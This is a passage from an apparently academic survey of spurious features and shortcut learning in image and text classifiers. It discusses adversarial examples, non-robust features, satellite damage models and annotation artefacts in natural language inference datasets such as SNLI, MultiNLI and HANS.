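Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) write in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that spurious features are difficult to define properly, and they accept that people also use context to become more confident. They therefore focus on a narrower class, harmful spurious features, which are enough by themselves to make the classifier predict a class when no object of that class is in the picture.

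The researchers' main example is the hummingbird feeder. A feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training pictures of hummingbirds, and part of one is visible in another 15%. The researchers collected photographs of feeders with no hummingbirds, and four classifiers labelled them "hummingbird". They did so even when there were bees on the feeder, although ImageNet has a class for bees.

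To find such features, the researchers used a network to generate images that strongly activated particular combinations of its internal units. One machine learning researcher reviewed the results for all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours and marked cases where the generated image and the matching training pictures mainly showed something other than the class object. A second person checked these and removed any they disagreed with, which left 322 features in 233 classes. For each of 100 of these features, the team gathered 75 real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. They kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had mislabelled, so the collection shows that these errors happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often users would encounter them.

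This test depends less on the designer's intention than the workers' rule does. If a photograph contains a bee and no hummingbird, "hummingbird" is the wrong label whatever the designer wanted the classifier to use. A photograph of an empty feeder is less clear, because none of the 1,000 classes is for feeders. A classifier that must choose one of those classes has no correct answer, and "hummingbird" may be the most sensible guess.

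The test also needs someone to decide in advance which features are candidates. A wooden decoy has the shape of a duck, and a classifier may well label it "drake". The shape would then be enough to trigger the class with no duck present, as the feeder is for hummingbirds. Nobody would call the shape spurious for that reason, and the human reviewers would have screened it out because they were looking for patterns that don't belong to the object. The test for harmful features therefore relies on the same distinction between the object and its surroundings.

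It also misses some cues. In the earlier example of a horse classifier that adds up points, the source tag supplied 7 of the 10 points needed for the label "horse". The tag alone would never produce that label, so it would not count as harmful, even though erasing it from some horse pictures would change the label.

It can be hard even to tell whether the object is present. Neuhaus and colleagues found a way to cancel the contribution of harmful features without retraining, which lowered one network's accuracy on the ordinary test from 57.4% to 56.8%. They regard this drop as partly a good sign, because in classes such as "puck" the standard cropping of test pictures often cuts out the object, so a network could give the expected label only by using the surroundings. For the state-of-the-art networks they tested, the correction lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

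### When removing a cue makes predictions worse

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves that removing an irrelevant feature can do harm even when the relevant features fully determine the label.

In their simplest example, the label is a number, y = 2a + 2b, where a and b are the core features. The spurious feature is s = a + kb, for some fixed k. Since a and b determine s, it adds no information. Suppose the only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many rules fit this example. Like many training procedures, theirs picks the rule with the smallest sum of squared weights.

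Without s, that rule is y = 2a. With s, it is y = a + s, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 2. Neither rule has learned anything about b directly, but the second gives b a weight of k through s. Consider a new example with a = 1 and b = 1, for which the correct answer is 4:

| Rule | Prediction if k = 2 | Prediction if k = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the spurious feature: 2a | 2 | 2 |
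| With the spurious feature: a + s | 4 | 0 |

Removing the spurious feature turns a perfect prediction into a poor one if k is 2, but helps if k is −2. The single training example is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it whether removal will help. Khani and Liang also prove that removing the spurious feature is not guaranteed to help even when it is independent of the label in both training and test data.

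Their proofs concern simple linear rules with fewer training examples than features, but they found similar effects in neural networks. One network predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. In another experiment with these photographs, removing hair colour made the network more sensitive to earrings. The researchers could remove a cue and keep roughly the same average accuracy by training with additional unlabelled examples. A feature that is irrelevant to someone who knows everything else may still help a classifier trained on too few examples, so knowing what defines the label doesn't settle which features to remove.

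Correction methods are also hard to rank. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. On their measure of how much difficulty a correlation adds, Waterbirds scores 1.32 and NICO++ scores −0.47, which suggests that spurious correlation isn't the main problem in NICO++.

They propose that a useful benchmark should make ordinary training fail on some groups, give different methods different scores, and agree most closely with benchmarks of similar difficulty. One of the eight benchmarks they examined met none of these conditions. On five of the eight datasets where they could test this, picking the method that did best on the most similar benchmark worked better than picking the one with the best average. A method's success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that it will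 remove the right cues elsewhere.

### Damaged buildings in intact streets

Satellite images of disasters present the same problem with more at stake. Damage tends to cluster, so the state of a building's neighbours is a good guide to its own. In *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that compare images from before and after a disaster. All were right about 94% to 96% of the time when at least three quarters of a building's neighbours had the same level of damage as it did. But they missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones.

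Such buildings might simply be harder to judge, so the researchers cut buildings out of the images and pasted them unchanged onto empty ground in other neighbourhoods. They tested seven of the models this way and left out floods. The models classified 73% to 87% of intact buildings as damaged when these were moved among heavily damaged ones, and recognised the damage in only 11% to 23% of damaged buildings moved among intact ones.

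Whether this is a fault depends partly on the task. A model that judges by neighbourhood may work well for an agency that wants to know roughly how many buildings in a city need repair, but not for a rescue team looking for the one collapsed house in an intact street. Damaged buildings with mostly intact surroundings can also be more common than they are in the benchmark. Outside floods, they make up only 10% of its damaged buildings, compared with 43% in the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes.

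For floods, however, the surroundings are part of what the label means. The benchmark's damage scale counts water around a building as minor damage and a building surrounded by water or mud as major damage. Moving a house out of the water would change its correct label, but moving a duck out of the water would not. The published scale determines whether the surroundings are relevant, so the answer doesn't depend on the model's developer.

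The experiments support this distinction. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier on only the building and a narrow rim around it, and compared it with one that was also given the surroundings. They scored both on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common damage levels equal weight. Without the surroundings, the score was 0.09 lower for floods but only 0.01 lower for other disasters. Moving buildings around hardly affected the building-only classifier, but it still missed 38% to 46% of the destroyed buildings that stood among mostly intact ones, so reliance on the neighbourhood was not the only cause of those errors.

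In their remedy, the researchers still use the neighbourhood as evidence. They multiply an existing model's probabilities by those of the building-only classifier and another classifier trained on buildings with swapped surroundings, much as Mac Aodha and colleagues multiplied the evidence from photograph and place. This improved all nine models on isolated buildings without reducing any model's overall accuracy. For floods, the same combination made five of the nine models worse, so the researchers use the existing model alone.

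## Image patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see

People can see the water behind a duck in a photograph and judge whether a classifier should use it, but neural networks also use features that people cannot see. Many of these features predict the label in new photographs too, so a critic who calls them wrong can't simply point to poor results. The usual objection is that no person would identify the object that way, which appeals to the standard of human-likeness.

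Researchers came across such features by studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. A common method is to calculate how making each pixel a little lighter or darker would change the network's scores, then adjust all the pixels in the direction that favours a wrong label. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) discusses a well-known case in which a network recognised a panda in one picture but labelled an altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although people can't tell the two pictures apart. Pictures altered to fool one network often fool others with a different design and different training data, and even produce the same wrong label. That would be surprising if the first network had only memorised accidents of its own training set.

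### How a feature can be both useful and fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial examples work because networks rely on features that really do predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse. They define a feature as a function f that gives each image x a number, such as how furry the image looks. They scale the numbers to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if, for some ρ above 0,

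E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over the data distribution. The product is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so a high average means that the feature predicts the label well. The feature is robustly useful if, for some γ above 0,

E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here δ is a change to the image and Δ(x) is the set of changes an attacker may make. The minimum corresponds to the most damaging change in that set.

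Suppose two measurements of a picture help separate cats (+1) from dogs (−1), and an attacker can shift either measurement by up to 0.02.

| | Coarse measurement | Fine measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Average for cats and for dogs | +1 and −1 | +0.01 and −0.01 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 1 | 0.005 |
| Accuracy when used alone | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.69 | −0.89 |

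The fine measurement predicts the label better than the coarse one until an attacker shifts it. A shift of 0.02 moves a typical cat to where the dogs usually are, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. The same shift is negligible on the coarse measurement, where the animals vary much more. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for two bell-shaped clusters of data. They show that a classifier is vulnerable to the extent that changes that are small by the attacker's measure are large relative to the natural variation in the data. Ordinary training rewards only how well a measurement predicts the label, so it does not penalize a network for using the fine one.

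### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to show that real photographs contain both kinds of feature. They started with a robust network, made by adversarial training, which means training on the most damaging permitted version of each picture. For each training picture, they adjusted the pixels of another, randomly chosen picture until it produced nearly the same activity in the network's last internal layer as the original did. They gave the rebuilt picture the original's label. Features that the network didn't use came from the random picture, so they no longer predicted the label.

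The team then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network. The table shows accuracy on the original test photographs. Each attack size limits the total change to a picture. A change of 0.5, spread evenly, would alter each colour value by less than 1% of its range.

| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
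|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training pictures made an ordinarily trained network much harder to fool, so the fragility came at least partly from the data.

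The other experiment tested whether the fragile features are enough to classify photographs by themselves:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. Take a training photograph, for example of a cat, and choose a target class, for example "deer".
3. Alter the photograph slightly until the network labels it "deer". To a person it still shows a cat.
4. Save the altered photograph with the label "deer".
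5. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.
6. Test the new network on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

To a person, the new training set looks almost entirely mislabelled. Yet when the team chose the target classes at random, the new network labelled 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a set of larger photographs in nine broad animal classes, accuracy was 87.9%.

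A second version used a fixed rule to label every cat "deer", every deer "dog", and so on. The visible animal therefore predicted the training label perfectly, even though the label named a different animal. A network that learned only from what people see would label every cat in the test "deer". The new network labeled 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs by this shifted rule, but it gave 43.7% their true labels. It could have learned the true labels only from the alterations, so the patterns that made a cat look like a deer to the first network must also occur in ordinary photographs of deer.

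### Fragile is different from inhuman

The horse classifier's source tag appeared in only one collection, and the hospital cue could mislead a network at a new hospital. Those objections are harder to apply to these patterns, because the networks trained with random and fixed wrong labels still scored 55% and 44% on a separately built test set that differs slightly from CIFAR-10. The remaining objections are that small changes destroy the patterns and that people don't use them. Critics often raise both together, but either can be true without the other.

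People routinely rely on the decimal point in a price, even though it is fragile, since erasing a few pixels turns 1.50 into 150. Buckner points out that many animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cell, where most people have three. Such an animal can see strong contrasts in a bird's plumage that look dull to us. These contrasts can cover a whole patch of plumage, so a feature that people can't see needn't be fragile.

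Fragility is an objection to deploying a classifier where attacks are likely. Based on the first CIFAR-10 table, the ordinary network makes fewer errors overall than the adversarially trained one as long as fewer than about 6% of its inputs come from an attacker using changes of size 0.5. A bank that checks faces has to consider that risk, but a company sorting its own holiday photographs can probably ignore it.

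People help define which changes count as small, since the limit is meant to keep anyone from noticing the alteration. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon because the features are fragile only by a measure of similarity that people chose. But once the permitted changes are fixed, anyone can test whether a feature survives them.

A classifier that relies on a feature people don't use won't necessarily make errors because of it, so objecting to that reliance requires some other reason. Much of the debate about these experiments is about whether the patterns count as features in a meaningful sense.

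### Replies to the experiments

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several comments on the work. In one, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier rather than patterns in the data. These didn't fool other networks, and new networks couldn't learn to classify photographs from them. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that such examples exist but argue that removing every quirk would still leave adversarial examples that depend on useful features.

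Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a subtler problem with the random labels. Visible features start out unrelated to random labels, so an alteration that even slightly strengthens an image's visible deer features might teach the new network something about visible deer. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the fixed rule excludes this, because visible features there strongly indicate the wrong class and a slight alteration can't reverse that. The 43.7% from the fixed rule is therefore better evidence than the higher 63.3% from the random labels.

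*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can also learn from wrong labels when the images are unaltered. If one network labels a horse on grass a "frog" because frog pictures are often green, a second network trained on such mistakes can learn to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. Wallace objects that the first network may simply be passing on what it has learned. Engstrom and colleagues agree that something like this happens but argue that it supports their view, because a second network that learned only useless features from the first would itself be useless.

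Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a stronger objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They reasoned that a truly useful feature should help under many ways of training. They tried ordinary training with labels and three methods without labels, in which a network learns to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in missing patches, or remove random noise. For each method, they trained networks on pictures containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then added a simple classifier on top and measured its accuracy. They divided this by the accuracy the same method reached with the original pictures and, for each kind of feature, took the lowest of the four ratios.

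On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307. The corresponding scores from the 2019 experiments, with ordinary training alone, were close, at 0.854 and 0.823. Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also question the robust features, because a network trained on the rebuilt "robust" pictures kept only about 12% accuracy in one test under a stronger attack than the 2019 team had used.

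This is good evidence that the fragile patterns are narrower than the visible ones, but they are still useful to a classifier trained with labels. Li and colleagues compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern planted in training pictures to trigger a certain label. But a backdoor predicts the label only in pictures where somebody has planted it, and the 2019 networks correctly labelled test photographs to which nobody had added anything. The score also depends on which training methods the researchers include. It is the worst result among those methods, so adding a fifth could only lower it or leave it unchanged. Developers face the same difficulty when they choose the environments in which a correlation has to stay stable.

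### Whiskers, noses and noise

Some of the invisible patterns may be related to things people can see. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that a fragile feature can respond to a small part of something people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. An alteration aimed at a whisker feature would look like noise, even though the feature normally responds to whiskers.

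To test this, they trained networks on the pictures that look mislabelled, from which a network should learn mainly fragile features. They then tested the networks on pictures rebuilt so that only robust features predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks would do no better than guessing. The table gives the range of accuracies over four versions of the rebuilt pictures.

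| Labels used in training | CIFAR-10 | Nine animal classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21% to 23% | 24% to 31% |
| Fixed wrong class | 11% to 14% | 22% to 24% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11% |

The fixed rule is again the stricter test, and under it the CIFAR-10 networks score barely above chance. But Springer and colleagues note that without any overlap the networks should score below chance, because the visible features lead them to wrong answers. The animal pictures give clearer support. Neither result shows that all or even most fragile features are connected with visible ones.

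People also have some sense of what the networks respond to. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people saw adversarial images and guessed, well above chance, which labels a network had given them. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks match pictures to the things they resemble much as people do, but haven't learned to distinguish resembling a thing from appearing to be one, as people do when they see a cloud that looks like a dog. Boge replies that these experiments cover only a selection of adversarial images and can't account for the rest.

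It is sometimes hard to show that people don't use a particular feature. A person who recognises a cat by its face is presumably also using the whiskers, without being able to say how much they contributed.

### Confident labels from scattered pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) found evidence that people cannot see in unaltered pixels, whereas adversarial examples depend on somebody altering the picture. They masked a picture's pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5% were left. The remaining pixels looked like scattered dots.

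One type of network classified 95.2% of complete CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. When it was given only 5% of the pixels in each picture, it still got 94.8% right and was slightly more confident. Four people who tried to classify such fragments got 19.2% right on average, whereas people get about 94% of complete pictures right. In larger photographs from ImageNet, the pixels sufficient for a confident label often lay outside the object. For "pizza" they included the edge of the plate and the table, and for "traffic light" they were in the sky.

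These fragments resemble the sufficient reasons that Darwiche and Hirth defined, but they give a weaker guarantee. Carter and colleagues show only that a fragment is enough to produce the prediction when the rest of the image is blank, so other evidence in a complete image might outweigh it.

The researchers also trained new networks on the fragments alone, and these scored 95.0% on fragments of test pictures. They take this as proof that the fragments contain valid statistical patterns. That may not follow, because the original network's prediction determined which pixels were kept, and the positions of those pixels might reveal the prediction. Choosing pixels at random avoids this problem. Networks trained and tested on a random 5% of each picture's pixels scored 51.3%, about five times the rate for guessing, so even scattered pixels contain a good deal of information about the object.

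Carter and colleagues call the patterns both statistically valid and spurious. By "spurious" they evidently mean that the patterns mean nothing to people, since they don't dispute that the patterns predict the label. They found the same behaviour in a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, so making a network resistant to these attacks doesn't necessarily make it rely on patterns that people find meaningful.

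They offer some evidence that relying on fragments can hurt. Networks needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence in pictures they got wrong than in pictures they got right. Randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels in training and testing made the networks need larger fragments. It lowered the accuracy of the same type of network from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary pictures, but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on pictures with blur, noise and other damage. This gives a developer who expects damaged pictures a reason to change the network, and the reason would be just as good if people could make sense of the fragments.

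### Artefacts, between error and discovery

Buckner thinks that researchers have argued too much about whether the patterns are noise or real properties of the world. Some may be artefacts, which are regular patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and what it measures. A lens flare, for example, is good evidence of where the light source was, but the bright disc in the photograph was not in the scene.

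An artefact can be useful to someone who knows where it comes from but mislead someone who doesn't. The pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, and a naive listener may conclude that the horn has changed its note. Weather forecasters use the same effect to measure speed. Buckner also discusses the Gibbs phenomenon, in which a sum of smooth waves used to approximate a signal overshoots where the signal jumps. On a heart recording, the overshoot could help to locate the beats, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake.

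Buckner acknowledges that if artefacts are processing effects that nobody wants, whether a pattern is an artefact depends on the purpose. But as with the asthma rule, the consequences of using the pattern for a given purpose do not depend on what anyone wants.

Buckner suggests ways to recognise artefacts. One is to intervene on the predictive feature and see whether the thing it predicts changes. Riding through a certain forest in flickering sunlight used to reliably give Buckner a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across one's vision. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but, as he observes, treating it with medicine would not have changed the forest. A second way is triangulation, which is to investigate the same question with several methods and trust a result more if they agree.

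Triangulation gives mixed results for the fragile patterns. They reappear in networks of different designs, but mostly fail under the training methods that Li and colleagues tried. Buckner anticipates this difficulty, pointing out that researchers don't know what to vary until they know which choices produce which features.

### Green, grue and the choice of features

Buckner traces this to what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Suppose every emerald anyone has examined is green. We conclude that emeralds found next year will be green too. Now define "grue" as "green before the end of this year or blue after it". Every emerald examined so far has also been grue, so by the same reasoning we should conclude that next year's emeralds will be grue, and therefore blue. The observations fit both conclusions equally well, and examining another thousand emeralds before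 the year ends wouldn't help us choose between them.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition includes a date. He introduced "bleen", which means blue before t and green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue before t and bleen after it", so for them the definition of "green" would include a date. Goodman concluded that we favour "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices, which might be a historical accident.

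The riddle strengthens one part of the relativity argument and weakens another. It confirms that training examples alone can't determine which features to rely on. For example, a rule that uses an animal's shape until time t and the colour of the ground afterwards fits every photograph taken before t. But all reasoning from experience has this limit, including the belief that emeralds will stay green. If this limit made judgements about features mere preference, ordinary science would be mere preference too, and few people who call a classifier's reasons subjective would accept that.

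W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped our senses to pick out features that helped our ancestors survive, so the features that seem natural to us have a record of success. This bears on human-likeness because it gives people some reason to trust the shape of an animal over a pattern of dots, though the reason is weaker in subjects our ancestors never dealt with, such as protein folding. Buckner adds that Quine himself expected mature sciences to gradually replace our inborn sense of similarity with whatever features best served prediction and research.

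We may also be able to reject some grue-like features without appealing to human habits. Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), one of the comments Buckner discusses, describes a "containment", which mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. The mixture counts as useful but fragile, although the robust part alone would predict the label at least as well. A classifier that uses the mixture therefore becomes more fragile without predicting any better, whatever its designer prefers. But Engstrom and colleagues argue that containments can't explain their results, because under the fixed rule the robust part of the mixture would have pointed to the wrong class, and the new network would have failed on ordinary photographs.

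### When the aim is to do better than people

Boge uses the name "Actually Smart Hans", in contrast to Clever Hans, for a network that succeeds by using reliable features that people struggle or fail to recognise. This becomes a problem when such features occur throughout a large and complicated body of data and are very useful for prediction and discovery, because scientists would then have correct predictions without the concepts needed to understand them.

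Boge describes an experiment in which a network called SciNet learned to predict the motion of a pendulum. One of three internal units tracked the damping, another tracked the spring constant, and the third did almost nothing. The researchers could interpret the units because physicists already had both concepts and knew what to plot the units against. If a network had found a quantity that nobody had thought of, researchers would have had no known quantity to compare it with.

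Boge writes that scientists want the "right reasons" for a network's success, but the phrase has a different sense here. The network's reasons may be good even though no one understands them, and changing the network to use familiar features might only make its predictions worse.

Requiring a classifier to use the same features as people is therefore a troublesome general standard. AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, matched the accuracy of laboratory measurements in two thirds of the cases in a 2020 competition, according to Boge. Nobody would call its predictions wrong because chemists couldn't have made them in the same way. Or suppose that radiologists find 80 of every 100 early tumours, and a network finds 95 by using a texture that no radiologist can see. If restricting the network to features that radiologists use brought it down to their level, 15 more of every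 100 tumours would be missed. The texture might come from one hospital's scanner, but testing the network at other hospitals is the way to find out, whether or not radiologists can see the texture.

Human-likeness is a more persuasive standard when the label concerns human perception. The altered panda image came from a photograph of a panda, so "gibbon" is wrong regardless of what people see in it. But many adversarial images are artificial and show no real object, and Buckner notes that there is usually no fact about what they "really" depict. If the task is to say what such an image looks like to people, human judgement determines which answers are correct, but not how a network should reach them. A network could give every correct answer by a method that no person uses.

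People may also want reasons they can check. Ilyas and colleagues warn that, as long as networks rely on features people cannot see, no explanation of their decisions can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. A hospital could therefore require its classifiers to use only features that doctors recognise, so that doctors can question individual diagnoses, and accept some loss of accuracy. A network that relied on the invisible texture would break that rule even if all its diagnoses were correct.

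## Negation words and word overlap in sentence-pair classification

People cannot see the fragile patterns that image classifiers use, but in text the contested cue is often an ordinary word such as "not". Much of the research on such cues concerns a task called natural language inference. A classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and says whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). These examples come from SNLI, a large collection of such pairs:

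| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Entailment |
| The same | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Neutral |
| The same | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Contradiction |

The premises in SNLI are photo captions. Paid online workers read each caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. A later collection, MultiNLI, used the same method with premises from several kinds of writing.

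### Answering without the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, the corresponding figures were 53.9% and 35.4%.

The clues came from the workers' habits. They often used a word such as "nobody", "no" or "never" to contradict a caption. They added a purpose to write something that might be true, and replaced a specific word like "dog" with a general one like "animal" to write something that had to be true. The instructions probably encouraged this, because their sample answers included "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". The word "cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

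A classifier that never sees the premise can't judge how the hypothesis relates to it, even if the classifier's score suggests that it can. The hypothesis "The man is not asleep" follows from the premise "The man is running" and conflicts with the premise "The man is snoring", but a classifier given only the hypothesis has to give the same answer both times.

To test whether classifiers that see both sentences also use these clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading classifiers scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that it relied on the clues, although the easy pairs may also be simpler in other ways. It must also have compared the sentences, because a classifier that only followed the clues would have failed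 on nearly all the hard pairs.

Gururangan and colleagues point out that the clues do not make any single example incorrect. The problem is that the clues appear more often with some labels than with others, and deleting examples can create a new imbalance. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that a pair is not a contradiction. Replacing the workers with language models doesn't necessarily help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis also do well on pairs that language models wrote.

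### Sentences on which word overlap misleads

Another cue, word overlap, depends on both sentences. If every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the premise usually implies the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs in MultiNLI that fit this rule and 261 that break it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. Of the exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier could handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation.

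The researchers built a test called HANS from 30 sentence templates, generating 1,000 pairs from each. Every pair fits the overlap rule or one of two narrower versions of it, but the premise implies the hypothesis in only half of them. They tested four classifiers trained on MultiNLI. The strongest was BERT, a neural network already trained on a large body of general text, which scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test.

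| Rule | Example on which it fails | BERT's accuracy when the rule is right | BERT's accuracy when the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The premise contains all the hypothesis's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

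The other three classifiers scored at most 11% on sentence pairs where a rule gave the wrong answer, while guessing would have scored 50%. Online workers averaged only 76%, but they did about equally well whether or not the premise implied the hypothesis. Three linguists averaged 97%.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT got almost every HANS pair right, so it was able to learn the distinctions. But it did not always learn the general principle. In one experiment, the researchers left some templates out of the added pairs, including all those in which a passive premise implies the hypothesis, as in "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". BERT then got none of the pairs from those passive templates right. The added pairs still included passive premises that did not imply the hypothesis, so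 BERT may have learned that passives never do.

A low HANS score can reflect more than reliance on word overlap. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, on pairs with high overlap but no entailment. It classified 56.2% of these pairs correctly in HANS and 93.6% in MultiNLI. HANS requires understanding constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and sentences that begin with "probably", so some of the errors may reflect unfamiliar grammar. The MultiNLI score could also overstate the model's ability if many of those pairs contain a negation that reveals the answer.

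### How newer models do

Classifiers trained on MultiNLI still have this weakness. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the baseline models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs. That answer is correct for only half of the pairs, so the models were right on at most about 11% of the other half.

Large language models can do the task from instructions, without training on these collections. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests how much of their accuracy remains when the nouns are removed, which often makes it impossible to tell what the sentences are about. On MultiNLI, a RoBERTa classifier trained on the collection kept 72% of its advantage over guessing, while GPT-4o kept 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. We would expect this if RoBERTa had learned more of the patterns specific to MultiNLI. On RTE, a smaller collection, however, RoBERTa kept only 19%, while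 the language models kept between 17% and 48%. Some of the remaining accuracy may also be legitimate, because a negation or a verb can determine the answer without any nouns.

Word overlap may still affect how well language models perform. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tended to do worse on pairs with fewer shared words. This is only a correlation, and such pairs may be harder for other reasons.

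### Defining spuriousness by counting

These studies began with cues that researchers already distrusted. The proposal by Gardner and colleagues that no single word should predict the label is meant to identify such cues from the data. With K equally common labels, their condition for every word xᵢ and label y is

P(y | xᵢ) = 1/K

They argue that if a word breaks this condition, a classifier that relies on it has learned how people choose words rather than how words combine to form meanings.

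They model the source of such correlations as a person who discards some examples. Suppose there are two labels, and a word appears equally often with each. The person keeps every positive example that contains the word but discards a share r of the negative ones. For every positive example that remains, there are 1 − r negative ones, so the positive share becomes

P(positive | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

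If the person discards one negative example in ten, this is 52.6%. More data from the same person would not bring it back to 50%, but would make the imbalance easier to detect. The usual test statistic, z, divides the gap from 50% by the variation expected by chance. With 100 examples of the word, z is about 0.5, which chance could easily produce. With 10,000 it is about 5.3, which passes even a threshold made strict to allow for testing all 28,000 words in SNLI.

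In SNLI, this test flags many more words than the obvious negations. The words most clearly tied to the neutral label are "for" and "to", perhaps because workers often added a purpose when writing neutral sentences. Gardner and colleagues gave a trained network one word at a time to see whether it had learned these associations. On average, the network gave a label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly tied to that label than for the 50 least tied to it. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the network treats the same words in a sentence.

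Gardner and colleagues allow exceptions to the condition. They also examined sentences in which a phrase could modify either a verb or a noun, as in "ate spaghetti with forks" and "ate spaghetti with meatballs". When the verb is "have" and the phrase begins with "of", the phrase almost always modifies the noun, as in "have a cup of tea". The combination therefore predicts the label, but they say it is not an artefact, because English hardly allows the alternative. They needed knowledge of grammar, as well as the counts, to decide this.

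### Correlation without influence, and influence without correlation

Eisenstein develops the objection about pizza reviews with a toy grammar, which shows that counting and causation can give opposite answers. Each sentence names a food, then has "was" or "wasn't" or an equivalent, then an adjective. The food and the sentiment occur together with these probabilities, where α sets how strongly they are linked:

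| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, so "pizza" predicts the label. But the word doesn't affect the label, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any sentence leaves its sentiment unchanged.

For the reverse case, let α be 0 and suppose that writers use these four phrases equally often:

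| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| was delicious | Positive |
| wasn't disappointing | Positive |
| was disappointing | Negative |
| wasn't delicious | Negative |

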